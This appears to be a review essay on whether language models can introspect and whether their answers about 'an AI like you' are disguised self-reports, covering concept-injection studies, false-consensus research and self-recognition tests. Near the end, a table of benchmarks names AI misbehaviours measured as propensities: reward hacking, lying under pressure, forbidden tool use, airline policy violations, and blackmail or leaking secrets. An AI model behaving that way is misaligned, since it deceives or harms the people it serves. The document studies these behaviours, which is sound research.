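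In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They told each model that a researcher would inject a "thought" in half the trials, then asked whether it detected one. At the most favorable layer, excluding incoherent answers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of the trials that had one, and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in the trials without an injection.

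However, an injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lederman and Mahowald therefore also showed the model a conversation between a researcher and another AI model, and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into the other model. They still injected the thought into the answering model, which had no evidence about the other one.

With injections at many layers, the model answered yes about the other AI as often as about itself. But with injections at certain early layers, it answered yes much more often about itself. The first version of the paper presented this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state.

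The researchers later lost confidence in that interpretation. The question about the model itself had been short, while the question about another AI came in a long prompt containing the other model's conversation. So they kept the long prompt and replaced "another AI model" with "yourself". At the early layers, Qwen now reported injections about as rarely as it had for the other AI. Asking it to answer "based on your current internals" didn't restore the higher rate. The length of the prompt, rather than the change of subject, had apparently produced most of the gap.

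The researchers also tried a short question about another AI, which asked Qwen to detect thoughts injected into a second participant called "Chat". Qwen said yes far more often than with the long version, but in many cases still significantly less often than when asked about itself. The remaining gap is some evidence for direct access, but the researchers are cautious about it because the second participant used an unfamiliar format and small changes to the prompt had large effects.

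Any experiment that compares questions about "you" with questions about "another AI" could have the same problem. If the questions also differ in length or format, the experimenter can't tell whether the answers differ because of which AI the question is about.

The experiment also shows that a model's own internal state can affect its answer about another AI. A disguised self-report requires this effect, but the effect alone doesn't make the answer a self-report, because an altered state can also change answers that don't describe it. In one setting, for example, injections also made Qwen say yes in 16.3% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

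Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that models can introspect in a limited way, because at some layers the models detected their own injections more often than any of these controls can explain. They think the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" about three-quarters of the time.

### The dispute over introspection in 2026

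Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to a model's privileged access to its own learned abstractions, roughly the concepts and associations it formed during training. On this reading, similarity and self-access are compatible explanations. Even if a model predicts that all others will answer as it would, it must still work out its own answer, and it does so with abstractions that a different model lacks. Lindsey doesn't think this shows that models are aware of their own processing, and prefers to call it self-modeling.

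Whether self-modeling counts as privileged access then depends on which other models we compare the model with. GPT-4o presumably lacks many of Llama 70B's abstractions, but a copy of Llama 70B trained from another random seed might have most of them. Song and colleagues' grammar experiment included such near-copies, but Binder and colleagues' experiment didn't.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) make the strongest new claim of a self-advantage. They gave leading models four tasks, without fine-tuning them for self-prediction. In one, a model predicts a particular word of its own response. In another, it predicts, without written reasoning, which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021, meaning that a difference this large would be unlikely if there were no real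 advantage). Even Qwen3-235B, which had the lowest self-prediction score, predicted itself better than the others predicted it.

This counts against the view that the advantage appears only after fine-tuning. But the paper describes no control for similarity, and one of the tasks seems to reward it. A model writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word. Two copies with the same associations should do well at this even without self-knowledge.

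Karvonen and colleagues found no self-advantage when they trained models to predict the effects of edits to a prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on 23,944 examples about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Similarity alone would have favored self-prediction, since the two models come from different families. Perhaps the task depended mainly on knowledge that both models could learn from the examples.

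Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change the answer. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that on more varied questions a model needs more training before it can use its self-knowledge.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examine what success on introspection tests means. They altered a model's internal processing of one sentence in a list of nine and asked the model which one they had altered. The base version of OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. But a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity was right 99.1% of the time. A similar classifier could find the altered sentence more often than chance even in an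 untrained network with random weights.

The model was therefore reporting something readily accessible. Rubin and colleagues say this doesn't rule out introspection, but it gives little reason to expect the model could report other parts of its processing. Its accuracy also fell to 37.7% when they made the change at a later layer.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more skeptical. They reexamined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers did as well using only the input text. They also repeated the concept injection test, adding trials that used a prompt saying the model was obsessed with some concept but left its internal activity unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as injections. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated"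 as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection.

Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection, which in their view also requires a model to represent its own states as states. They accept that self-simulation would provide privileged access but not this kind of representation. For questions about "a similar AI", however, only privileged access matters, because a disguised self-report needs accurate information about the model's behavior, whether or not the model is aware of how it got that information.

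The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, which seems right. The evidence for a self-advantage is best for short outputs and injected signals. None of the positive results on behavior described here comes from comparing a model with a near-identical one.

### What similarity predicts about close relatives

If similarity explains why a model's answers fit its own behavior, the answers should also fit the behavior of closely related models. In the grammar experiment, they did, both for models that differed only in random seed and for base and instruction-trained versions of the same model. "A similar AI" would most naturally refer to models related in these ways.

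If a model's answer about "a similar AI" matches its own behavior, that is weak evidence that the model was describing itself, because other models may behave the same way. Suppose Llama 70B answers 30 out of 100 when asked about a similar AI caving to pushback, and itself caves 30% of the time. If a near-copy of it also caves 30% of the time while Qwen caves 60% of the time, the answer fits the Llama models generally and may be a correct answer to the question as worded. If Qwen also caves 30% of the time, the answer could come from a general belief about AI assistants. The match suggests that the answer drew on something particular to Llama 70B only if the near-copy's rate is clearly different. Blandfort and Pawar compared models' answers with other models' behavior across nine tests, and found that the answers fit the other models' behavior almost as well as that of the model that gave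 them.

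## What would self-knowledge imply for a question about another AI?

Even if a model has privileged access to its own behavior, its answer about "a similar AI" is a disguised self-report only if that access covers the behavior in the question, the model uses it when asked about another AI, and the answer reflects the resulting estimate.

### From self-knowledge to the answer

Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage in predicting even single cases of caving, and a rate across many cases is harder to predict. To learn by self-simulation that it caves 30 times in 100, a model would have to simulate many exchanges and count how often it caved. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is a basic obstacle. In their interpretation, the processing that produces a reply also represents that reply's properties, but a rate across many situations exists only in the model's weights, and no single pass through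 the network represents it.

The model must also use its self-estimate when the question is about another AI. It could simulate itself whichever AI the question names, but answering from what it has read about AI assistants would be closer to what the question literally asks.

Finally, a model could internally estimate 30 and still write 0 if its training discourages it from describing any assistant as unreliable. Third-person wording seems to help only partly. In one comparison by Blandfort and Pawar, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly 0, as were 49% of those about a typical capable AI assistant. Some of these zeros may be the models' actual estimates.

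If each of the three steps is 70% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all three hold is about 34%.

*Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing* summarizes a similar debate in psychology about how people predict one another. According to simulation theory, people use their own mental processes as a model of the other person's, while according to "theory-theory", they apply general rules about how minds work. Both theories describe sincere attempts to predict someone else. A person who thinks "I would be annoyed, so she probably is too" is using their own reaction as evidence about hers, not indirectly admitting something about themselves. A model could use itself as evidence about another AI in the same way.

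### The weighted-answer model

The earlier formula for a mixed answer needs two more terms to describe real data:

$$a_i = w\,s_i + (1-w)\,g_i + b + e_i$$

The answer a, self-estimate s, general belief g and weight w mean the same as before, but a, s and g each have a separate value for each condition i. The bias b moves all the answers up or down together, and $e_i$ is random noise.

Suppose a model gives in to pushback in 10% of conversations about history, 30% about law and 60% about physics, while other models average 20%, 30% and 40%. For simplicity, assume that the model predicts its own rates exactly, that its predictions for models in general match the other models' averages, and that there is no bias or noise.

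| | History | Law | Physics | Correlation with the model's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own rate | 10% | 30% | 60% | |
| Answer if w = 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Answer if w = 0.5 | 15% | 30% | 50% | 0.999 |
| Answer if w = 0 (other models' average) | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.99 |
| Own rate minus other models' average | −10 | 0 | +20 | |

An answer that only repeats the average for other models has a correlation of 0.99 with this model's behavior, though it contains no information specific to this model. No realistic experiment with three subjects and a few dozen conversations in each could distinguish 0.99 from 1.00. Signed bias can't distinguish such an answer from a pure self-report either, because the answers with w = 0 are too low by an average of 3.3 points, and a pure self-report would be too low by the same amount if b were −3.3.

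We can determine w only from the differences in the bottom row. Subtracting the other models' average from the answers leaves −10, 0 and +20 for a pure self-report, −5, 0 and +10 for an even mixture, and zeros for a pure general belief. The slope of these remainders against the bottom row is w. A bias that is the same for every subject doesn't change the slope. With b = −5, for instance, the even mixture leaves −10, −5 and +5, and the slope is still 0.5.

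A test for disguised self-report therefore needs behaviors on which models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much models differ with the formula $1-(r/c)^2$, where r is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the cross-model mean (the other models' average), and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. In the example, with perfect measurement, the result is 1.3%. In their data it was about 4% for accuracy on knowledge questions and 10% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but up to about 97% for policy violations by agents. A model's correct prediction of which knowledge questions it will do badly on is therefore almost no evidence of self-knowledge, because nearly all models do badly on the same subjects.

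A researcher can't observe the model's general belief and has to use the other models' average instead, which can make a general belief look like a self-report. Suppose a developer trains a model on documents saying that AI assistants stand firm on historical facts. The model may then stand firm on history more often and also believe that assistants in general do so. Its answers about another AI would match how it differs from other models, even though they came from that general belief and not from self-knowledge.

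Blandfort and Pawar used such differences in a direct test. For each condition, they subtracted the model's answer about AI in general from its answer about itself, and checked whether this gap was larger where the model's own rate was further above the cross-model mean. In the example, a model that used w = 1 for itself and w = 0 for AI in general would show a perfect correlation. They ran four versions, with or without the actual test items and with one of two wordings of the setup. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero. In one version, the correlation was +0.22 for the pushback test alone but −0.14 for the knowledge test, so chance may explain both.

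The result suggests that asking about "you" adds no self-knowledge beyond what the question about AI in general already draws on. However, it doesn't rule out disguised self-report. In the weighted-answer model, the gap between the two answers depends on the difference between their weights. The gap would be uninformative if both weights were 0 or if both were 1, and disguised self-report predicts that both are 1. The answers also fit other models' behavior almost as well as the answering model's own, and this separate finding favors weights near 0.

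### Projection from a sample of one

People tend to think a choice is more common among their peers if they would make it themselves. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four stories that ended in a choice. In one, a supermarket asks to use a customer's filmed remark in a commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would agree, then said what they would do themselves. Those who would agree estimated 75.6% on average, and those who would refuse estimated 57.3%. Averaged over the four stories, students who would make the choice in question estimated that 65.7% of their peers would make it, 17.2 points higher than the 48.5% estimated by those who would not.

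The effect is relative to other people's estimates. Ross and colleagues note that someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few others would do it, but thinks it less odd than the rest of us do. In the weighted-answer model, b can lower everyone's estimate while w keeps the tightrope walker's estimate above other people's.

Ross and colleagues treated the effect as a bias, but Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that some of it is sound reasoning, because a person's own choice is evidence about what people do. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain the argument with an urn of 100 chips, each red or blue, in which every possible mix is equally likely. Before any chip is drawn, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is 50%. Drawing one blue chip makes the mostly blue mixes more likely and rules out an all-red urn.

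For a large population, let p be the share of people who would say yes, and suppose that every value of p is equally likely at first. After one yes, the probability of each value becomes proportional to p, and the expected share is

$$E[p \mid \text{yes}] = \int_0^1 p \cdot 2p\,dp = \frac{2}{3}$$

More generally, after k yeses among n people, the expected share is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. A person who knows only that they would say yes should estimate 67%, and one who knows only that they would say no should estimate 33%. Their estimates differ by 33 points, yet neither person has made a mistake. The Stanford students' gap was about half as large, but they presumably also knew something about their peers, which would justify a smaller gap.

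Projection can also make estimates more accurate. Most people are in the majority on most questions, so assuming that others agree with you is often right, as Hoch pointed out in 1987. Krueger and Clement asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 personality statements and what percentage of people would agree with each. The students' estimates correlated only weakly with the true percentages (0.07), and the correlation fell to 0.01 after the researchers controlled for the students' own answers. Projection therefore accounted for almost all of the little accuracy the students had.

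But people project more than the evidence justifies. In another experiment, Krueger and Clement asked students how many Stanford students had agreed to walk around campus wearing a large advertising sign. The students then learned that 20 randomly chosen participants had all agreed. After that, a student's own choice should have shifted their estimate by less than five percentage points. Students who would have agreed still gave estimates 14.9 points higher than those who would have refused.

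If a language model's answers about itself and about another AI rise and fall together, the model may therefore be projecting, which means using what it knows about itself as evidence about the other AI. Disguised self-report and general belief are also possible explanations.

### How much projection does "similar" justify?

The right amount of projection depends on how closely the other AI resembles the one answering. Suppose that models' rates scatter around an average g, and that the answering model knows its own rate s. Let ρ be the correlation between the two models' deviations from the average. If both models' rates vary equally widely and the relation is linear, the best estimate of the other AI's rate is

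$$g + \rho\,(s-g) = \rho\,s + (1-\rho)\,g$$

This is the weighted-answer model with w = ρ. In the physics example, where s is 60% and g is 40%, the best estimate is 40% for an unrelated AI, 50% for one with ρ = 0.5, and 60% for a near-copy. A sincere answer about a near-copy is therefore the same number as a disguised self-report. Asking about "a similar AI" is a poor way to tell the two apart, because the word "similar" justifies a high weight on the self.

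A model's own behavior deserves much less weight in answering a question about AI in general, at least if the model already has a lot of information about other AIs. In the urn formula, a person's own choice has a weight of 1/3 when it is the only evidence, but only 1/23 when 20 other people's choices are also known. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a survey scoring method, devised by Drazen Prelec in 2004, that relies on the same logic. The method rewards respondents for predicting other people's answers, and a respondent's best prediction takes their own answer into account. It works less well when everyone already knows how common each answer is, or when people give the same answer for different reasons. Both conditions could hold for language models, which have been trained on many descriptions of AI behavior and may give in for different reasons.

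Models may nevertheless have better grounds than people for assuming that their peers are like them. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured agreement between two respondents as a percentage of one respondent's agreement with itself when asked again. Two frontier models from rival labs reached 85%, while two human readers reached 15%. A model that assumes another model would answer as it does will often be right on tasks like these. It would often be wrong about agents' policy violations, where Blandfort and Pawar found that the pattern of violations was almost entirely specific to each model.

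People also seem to consider similarity when they project. Krueger and Clement report that in an earlier experiment, people projected too much when judging the general population or their own gender, but not when judging the other gender. Projection also doesn't always occur. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 73 people alternated between making choices and predicting another person's, and the preferences they attributed to others did not correlate significantly with their own. Researchers therefore have to test whether language models project, and onto whom.

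### The false consensus effect in language models

In an early test, reported in *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave the four Stanford stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model played 40 student characters. Half were Korean and half European American, and half of the 40 were men.

The researchers first let the models choose freely, but the choices were too one-sided to compare. GPT-4, for instance, chose individual term papers over group papers for all 40 characters. So the researchers instead told each model which option its character had chosen and asked what percentage of people would agree. Each model answered 320 questions, one for each combination of 40 characters, four stories and two options.

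The table shows how many points higher the estimate for an option was when the character had chosen it than when the character had chosen the alternative.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | Stanford students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 (n.s.) | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 (n.s.) | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 (n.s.) | 0.0 (n.s.) | 9.3 | 20.1 |
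| Space program | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 8.9 |

Twelve of the 16 differences were statistically significant ("n.s." marks the others), but three of the twelve were under four points. The average over all 16 was 10.6 points, compared with 17.2 for the students. For the space program story, Choi and colleagues mistakenly list 17.2, the students' average over all four stories, as the human result. The correct figure is 8.9, so Claude 3 also matched the human effect for that story.

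The experiment doesn't show that the models projected their own dispositions, because the choices came from the prompt. In terms of the weighted-answer model, the researchers supplied s and found that it influenced the answer. Other text in the prompt had a similar influence. When they added an argument against the character's choice to the supermarket story, the effect reversed for all four models, to as low as −33 points for Mixtral. The researchers mention that the effect also appeared when the models chose freely and both options occurred, but the models were still playing students and estimating what people, not other AIs, would do.

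*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reran the original study with models that made their own choices. Ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, took part in 12 classic experiments as simulated participants. The project scored, from 0 to 1, how likely the models' data and the human data were to support the same conclusion. The combined scores for the false consensus study and three other experiments on judgment ranged from 0.11 to 0.67, depending on the model and on how much information about the participant the prompt included. Because these scores pool four experiments, they don't show whether the newer models project, but they do show that we can't assume models reproduce human biases.

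In one of the 12 experiments, Princeton students made the opposite error. They said they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. Models might sincerely misjudge one another in the same way.

Researchers who ask models how common an opinion is face the same problem of interpretation. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) asked models how widespread certain stereotypes are, to avoid asking whether the models endorse them. It treats the answers as predictions about society and suggests that models may overestimate how common a stereotype is because it appears often in their training data. It recommends checking the predictions against surveys of people. Answers about other AIs can similarly be checked against other models' measured behavior.

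### What each reading predicts

The readings predict different results when a researcher changes one part of the test. The researcher can ask about AI in general instead of a similar AI, put the same question to another model, or retrain the model to change its behavior. Blandfort and Pawar ran tests of all three kinds.

No single change distinguishes all the readings. If the answer changes when the question is about a different AI, that counts against a pure disguised self-report, but the model could be projecting less onto a less similar AI or could believe that the two kinds of AI differ. Asking a different model is a better test of general belief, provided that the two models have similar beliefs about AI. Retraining the same model to behave differently is also a better test, provided that the retraining doesn't alter those beliefs.

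The predictions also assume that the model knows its own current rate. A retrained model that still describes its old behavior would give the same answer as before, even if its answer was a self-report. To a researcher, the unchanged answer would look like a general belief.

The table applies the predictions to the physics example, where the model caves 60% of the time and other models average 40%. It assumes that the model knows its own rate, that every model believes models in general cave 40% of the time, and that there is no bias or noise. For projection, the weight on the self is 0.5 when the question is about a similar AI and 0 when it is about AI in general.

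| Test | Disguised self-report | Projection | General belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model about a similar AI | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Change the subject: ask about AI in general | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Change the answerer: ask a model that caves 30% of the time about a similar AI | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Change the behavior: retrain the first model to cave 20% of the time, then ask about a similar AI | 20% | 30% | 40% |

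## Do models tell themselves apart from "an AI like you"?

How much a model should project its own behavior onto another AI depends on how similar the two are, so the wording of a third-person question matters. Suppose a researcher asks Llama 70B how often some other AI gives in to pushback. "GPT-4o" is a single system, which Llama's training text may describe. "Another AI model" could be any system except Llama 70B. "Capable AI agents in general", a wording Blandfort and Pawar used, calls for something like an average. "An AI like you" is the vaguest, since it could mean a second copy of Llama 70B, another Llama model or any chatbot.

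A model that answers differently for "another AI model" and "an AI like you" may not be using self-knowledge to do so.

### A guessing game with three kinds of opponent

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) compared these two phrases using a game. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins.

The best guess depends on how many steps ahead the other players think. If they guess at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If they all work that out, the average will be 33, so the best guess is 22. One more step gives 15, and repeating the reasoning forever gives 0. People typically guess between 22 and 33. A low guess suggests that a player expects the others to reason through many steps.

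Kim gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three otherwise identical prompts described the opponents as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model played 50 times with each prompt, for 4,200 trials in total. The table shows the median guesses of six of the models.

| Model | Against humans | Against "other AI models" | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
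| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Kim classified 21 of the 28 models as self-aware, including the first four in the table. Among these 21, guesses against other AI models were lower than guesses against humans by a median of 20 points. Guesses against "AI models like you" were lower than those against other AI models by a mean of only 1.15 points and a median of 0. Kim concludes that these models consider themselves the most rational players, followed by other AIs and then humans.

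### Does the game measure self-awareness?

The belief that AIs reason through more steps than people do is enough to produce the 20-point gap, even in a model without self-awareness. Kim's own analysis treats the gap as a measure of that belief.

People show a similar gap. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player version for money. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Self-recognition doesn't explain why they guessed lower against the chatbots, and neither does accurate knowledge of the chatbots, because both chatbots guessed 50.

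The models in Kim's experiment also overestimated their opponents. If all 28 had played one another with their average guesses against "other AI models", the overall average would have been 8.6 and the winning target 5.8, but 13 of the 28 had a median guess of 0. Those 13 may have believed that AIs in general play perfectly, or they may have worked out the answer 0 themselves and assumed other AIs would reason the same way. The game can't distinguish these explanations.

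The case for self-awareness therefore depends on the 1.15-point gap between "other AI models" and "AI models like you", although Kim's definition of self-awareness doesn't require this gap. Twelve of the 21 models had a median of 0, the lowest possible guess, against both kinds of AI opponent, and Kim acknowledges that the game can't measure a difference for such models. The whole gap comes from the other nine, whose medians fell by 0.25 to 5 points.

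The way Kim selected the 21 models also inflates the gap. Two Gemini models guessed lower against AIs than against humans but had a higher median for "AI models like you" than for "other AI models". Kim excluded them as anomalous, so none of the 21 could have a gap in the opposite direction. Across all 28 models, the mean gap is only 0.45 points.

The phrase "like you" does seem to have some effect. If we compare average guesses instead of medians, 20 of the 21 models guessed lower when they saw it. The exception, o1, guessed 0 every time against both kinds of AI.

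However, self-knowledge isn't needed to explain the lower guesses. Players who reason alike will choose the same number, and if they all choose 9, the target is 6, so each would do better to guess lower. The only shared guess that gives nobody a reason to change is 0. A model can work this out from the word "like" without knowing anything about how it plays. Researchers could test this by describing the opponents as "AI models that all reason like one another". If the guesses fell just as much, the drop would not depend on the word "you".

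### Which AIs does a model consider similar?

The gap would also be small if models treated nearly every AI as similar to themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that they do. The researchers showed five models one another's answers and reasoning on questions about morality, personality, decision theory and expert knowledge. Each model then rated how similar the other model was to itself, without seeing its own answers.

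Every rating was 62% or higher, and the ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which model was being judged. On the expert questions, the models rated one another as far more similar than their answers were. If these ratings are typical, models treat "an AI like you" and "another AI model" as almost the same group.

Models can still respond strongly to a statement about similarity. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They told each model how similar its opponent was, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that the prompt said came from dice rolls or coin tosses. The responses therefore don't show that a model has checked whether the other AI is like it.

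Telling a model that it is playing against itself also has an effect, but an inconsistent one. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a 20-round game in which each player decides how many of 10 points to put into a shared pot. Telling a model that its opponent was itself instead of "another AI agent" changed its average contribution by up to 4.2 points. Whether the contribution rose or fell depended on the model and on whether the players' instructions were selfish or cooperative. In a second version, the largest change was 1.3 points. The researchers had reworded the instructions for this version, but they had also stopped asking for reasoning and reminding the models who the opponent was, so the smaller effect may not be due to the wording alone.

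### Tracking another player's knowledge

A model could also reason about other agents without using a model of itself. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested how well models keep track of what they know and what others know.

In Ackerman's text-based game, the model plays a character in a room with a teammate and opponents. Suppose everyone sees a ball go into a bag, and the model's character then leaves while the others stay. The model is told that its character will have to name what is in the bag. A correct answer earns one point, and asking the teammate first loses half a point. The model should ask, because someone may have swapped the ball. If its character had been in the room for the last change, the model should pass and keep the half point.

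The matching task reverses the roles. The teammate leaves, someone swaps the ball, and the teammate will have to name what is in the bag. The model should give up half a point to tell the teammate. If the teammate saw the swap, the model should pass. A model that always chose the same action would score 50% on either task.

Ackerman tested 28 models. When they had to act without writing out any reasoning, the best recent models did as well as people at judging the teammate's knowledge, but no model did notably better than chance at judging its own. The ten human participants did well on both tasks.

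Ackerman then ran two control experiments on models that had at least partly succeeded at tracking other players without written reasoning. The first replaced the story with a list of what each player knew. The second kept the story, but the model answered direct questions about who knew what instead of choosing an action. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Whose knowledge | Original game | Knowledge listed in the prompt | Direct questions |
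|---|---|---|---|
| The model's character | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| The teammate | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |

The models understood the rules, since they did well when the prompt stated what each player knew. They had trouble working out from the story that their own character might have missed something, though they could work this out about a teammate.

This result is some evidence against the idea that models understand others by first modeling themselves. If they did, we would expect them to be at least as good at the task about themselves as at the one about others. The result also makes it more plausible that a model could answer a question about another AI using only general rules about how agents behave. But the evidence is indirect, because the "self" in this game is a character called player A, and the task is about what that character has seen. A model could fail at this and still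 predict its own replies well.

Written reasoning helped a lot, and with it several recent models reached human level on the task about themselves. Models that called their character "I" in their reasoning tended to do better than those that called it "you". Very heavy use of "I" didn't help, and it often appeared where a model repeatedly wrote that it knew the answer.

### Can models recognize their own text?

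To distinguish itself from a similar AI, a model would need to recognize what is distinctive about its own output. Early results suggested that some models can. According to *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from text by people and other models with better-than-chance accuracy.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) got much worse results with ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The researchers then showed every text to every model and asked whether it had written the text. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones.

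When the models had to choose a text's author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10% to 11% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these models had written only 40% of the texts.

When asked "Who are you?", nine of the ten models always gave the right model family, so the models' failure wasn't due to ignorance of their own names. The exception, GLM, called itself Claude half the time. In their written reasoning, four of the models often associated good writing with GPT, Claude and Gemini. They seem to have been judging by reputation rather than by similarity to their own writing.

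St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, show that part of the disagreement between studies comes from test format. They found that models generally do better when they compare two texts than when they judge one alone. Models also tend to claim whichever text they consider better as their own, so they are almost always right when the other author is a weaker model and do worse than chance when it is a stronger one.

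But some models probably can recognize their own text. St. Amand and colleagues used ratings from a public leaderboard to estimate how well each model would tell its own text from that of an equally capable author. In one format that compared two texts, the estimated accuracy was above chance for 21 of 23 model setups, and clearly above chance for 17.

A model could predict its own reply by simulating itself, without needing to recognize its own text. But to say how it differs from other AIs, it needs to know something about what they do, and Bai and colleagues' results suggest that models can be badly wrong about this.

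### What "you" refers to

Asking a model about "an AI like you" also assumes that it takes "you" to mean itself. This assumption fails for a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) collected 42,500 continuations of prompts about inner life from a small Pythia model at different points in its training. Pythia is a family of base models whose training text contains few conversations with chatbots. Only 62 of the continuations contained a first-person statement about being an AI, and on inspection all 62 were accidental. Given a question such as "Are you conscious?", the model continued with the kind of answer a person might give in an interview.

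Šekrst also studied OLMo 2, whose developers released versions from before and after assistant training. The base version was trained on some text about chatbots and often wrote about them, but for every continuation written in the first person as an AI, about 15 mentioned an AI in the third person. Most of the first-person continuations came from prompts asking for a story about a chatbot. After assistant training, first-person continuations were nearly twice as common as third-person ones.

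Even then, "you" didn't have a stable meaning. When asked whether it was conscious, the trained model usually answered that it was an AI language model and was not. But it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts at writing a diary entry as itself, with details such as walks by a river and waking to birdsong. These models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and much larger assistants may be more consistent.

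In a chat, "you" may refer to a role in the conversation rather than a particular model. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in a conversation as the assistant's message, the user's message or the system's instructions, then asked 25 open models who had written it. Seven reliably answered "you" for the assistant's message but not for the other two. For example, Qwen3.8-27B gave this answer with a probability of 0.77 for the assistant's message and at most 0.07 for the others.

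The text didn't have to come from the model being tested. The models that claimed it as their own were responding to its position in the conversation, not to a distinctive writing style. If "you" means whoever is speaking as the assistant, "an AI like you" could mean any AI assistant, and a model could answer the question from a general belief about assistants.

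## Is anything lost when the question asks about AI in general?

When asked about "you", a model might use information about itself that it doesn't use when asked about AI assistants in general. If so, its answers about "you" should predict its own behavior better. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by asking models both kinds of question and comparing each model's answers with its actual behavior.

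### The nine tests

They used nine tests built from public benchmarks. Some measure a single reply, and others measure a long task with tools.

| Test | Behavior measured | Conditions in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Answers an MMLU question correctly | 23 |
| Pushback | Abandons a correct MMLU answer when the user disagrees | 23 |
| Reward hacking | Picks a wrong MMLU option because the exam awards it more points | 23 |
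| Demographic bias (DiscrimEval) | Approves loans, parole and similar requests more or less often depending on who applies | 33 |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | Contradicts its own stated belief when its instructions push it to | 9 |
| Forbidden tools (PropensityBench) | Uses a forbidden tool as pressure to do so grows | 10 |
| Airline rule-breaking (τ²-bench) | Makes a booking change that the airline's policy forbids | 7 |
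| Airline hand-offs (τ²-bench) | Passes the customer to a human agent | 7 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmails, leaks secrets or lets someone die in a fictional company | 24 |

The nine results are not all independent evidence, because the first three tests share their MMLU questions and the two airline tests score the same recorded conversations.

The researchers tested six small and mid-size models, such as Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4 nano, and three frontier models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used each frontier model in two setups, one with reasoning off and one with low reasoning, for a total of 12 setups. For each *cell*, meaning one setup in one test, they correlated predicted rates with measured rates across conditions. They then averaged the correlations over cells.

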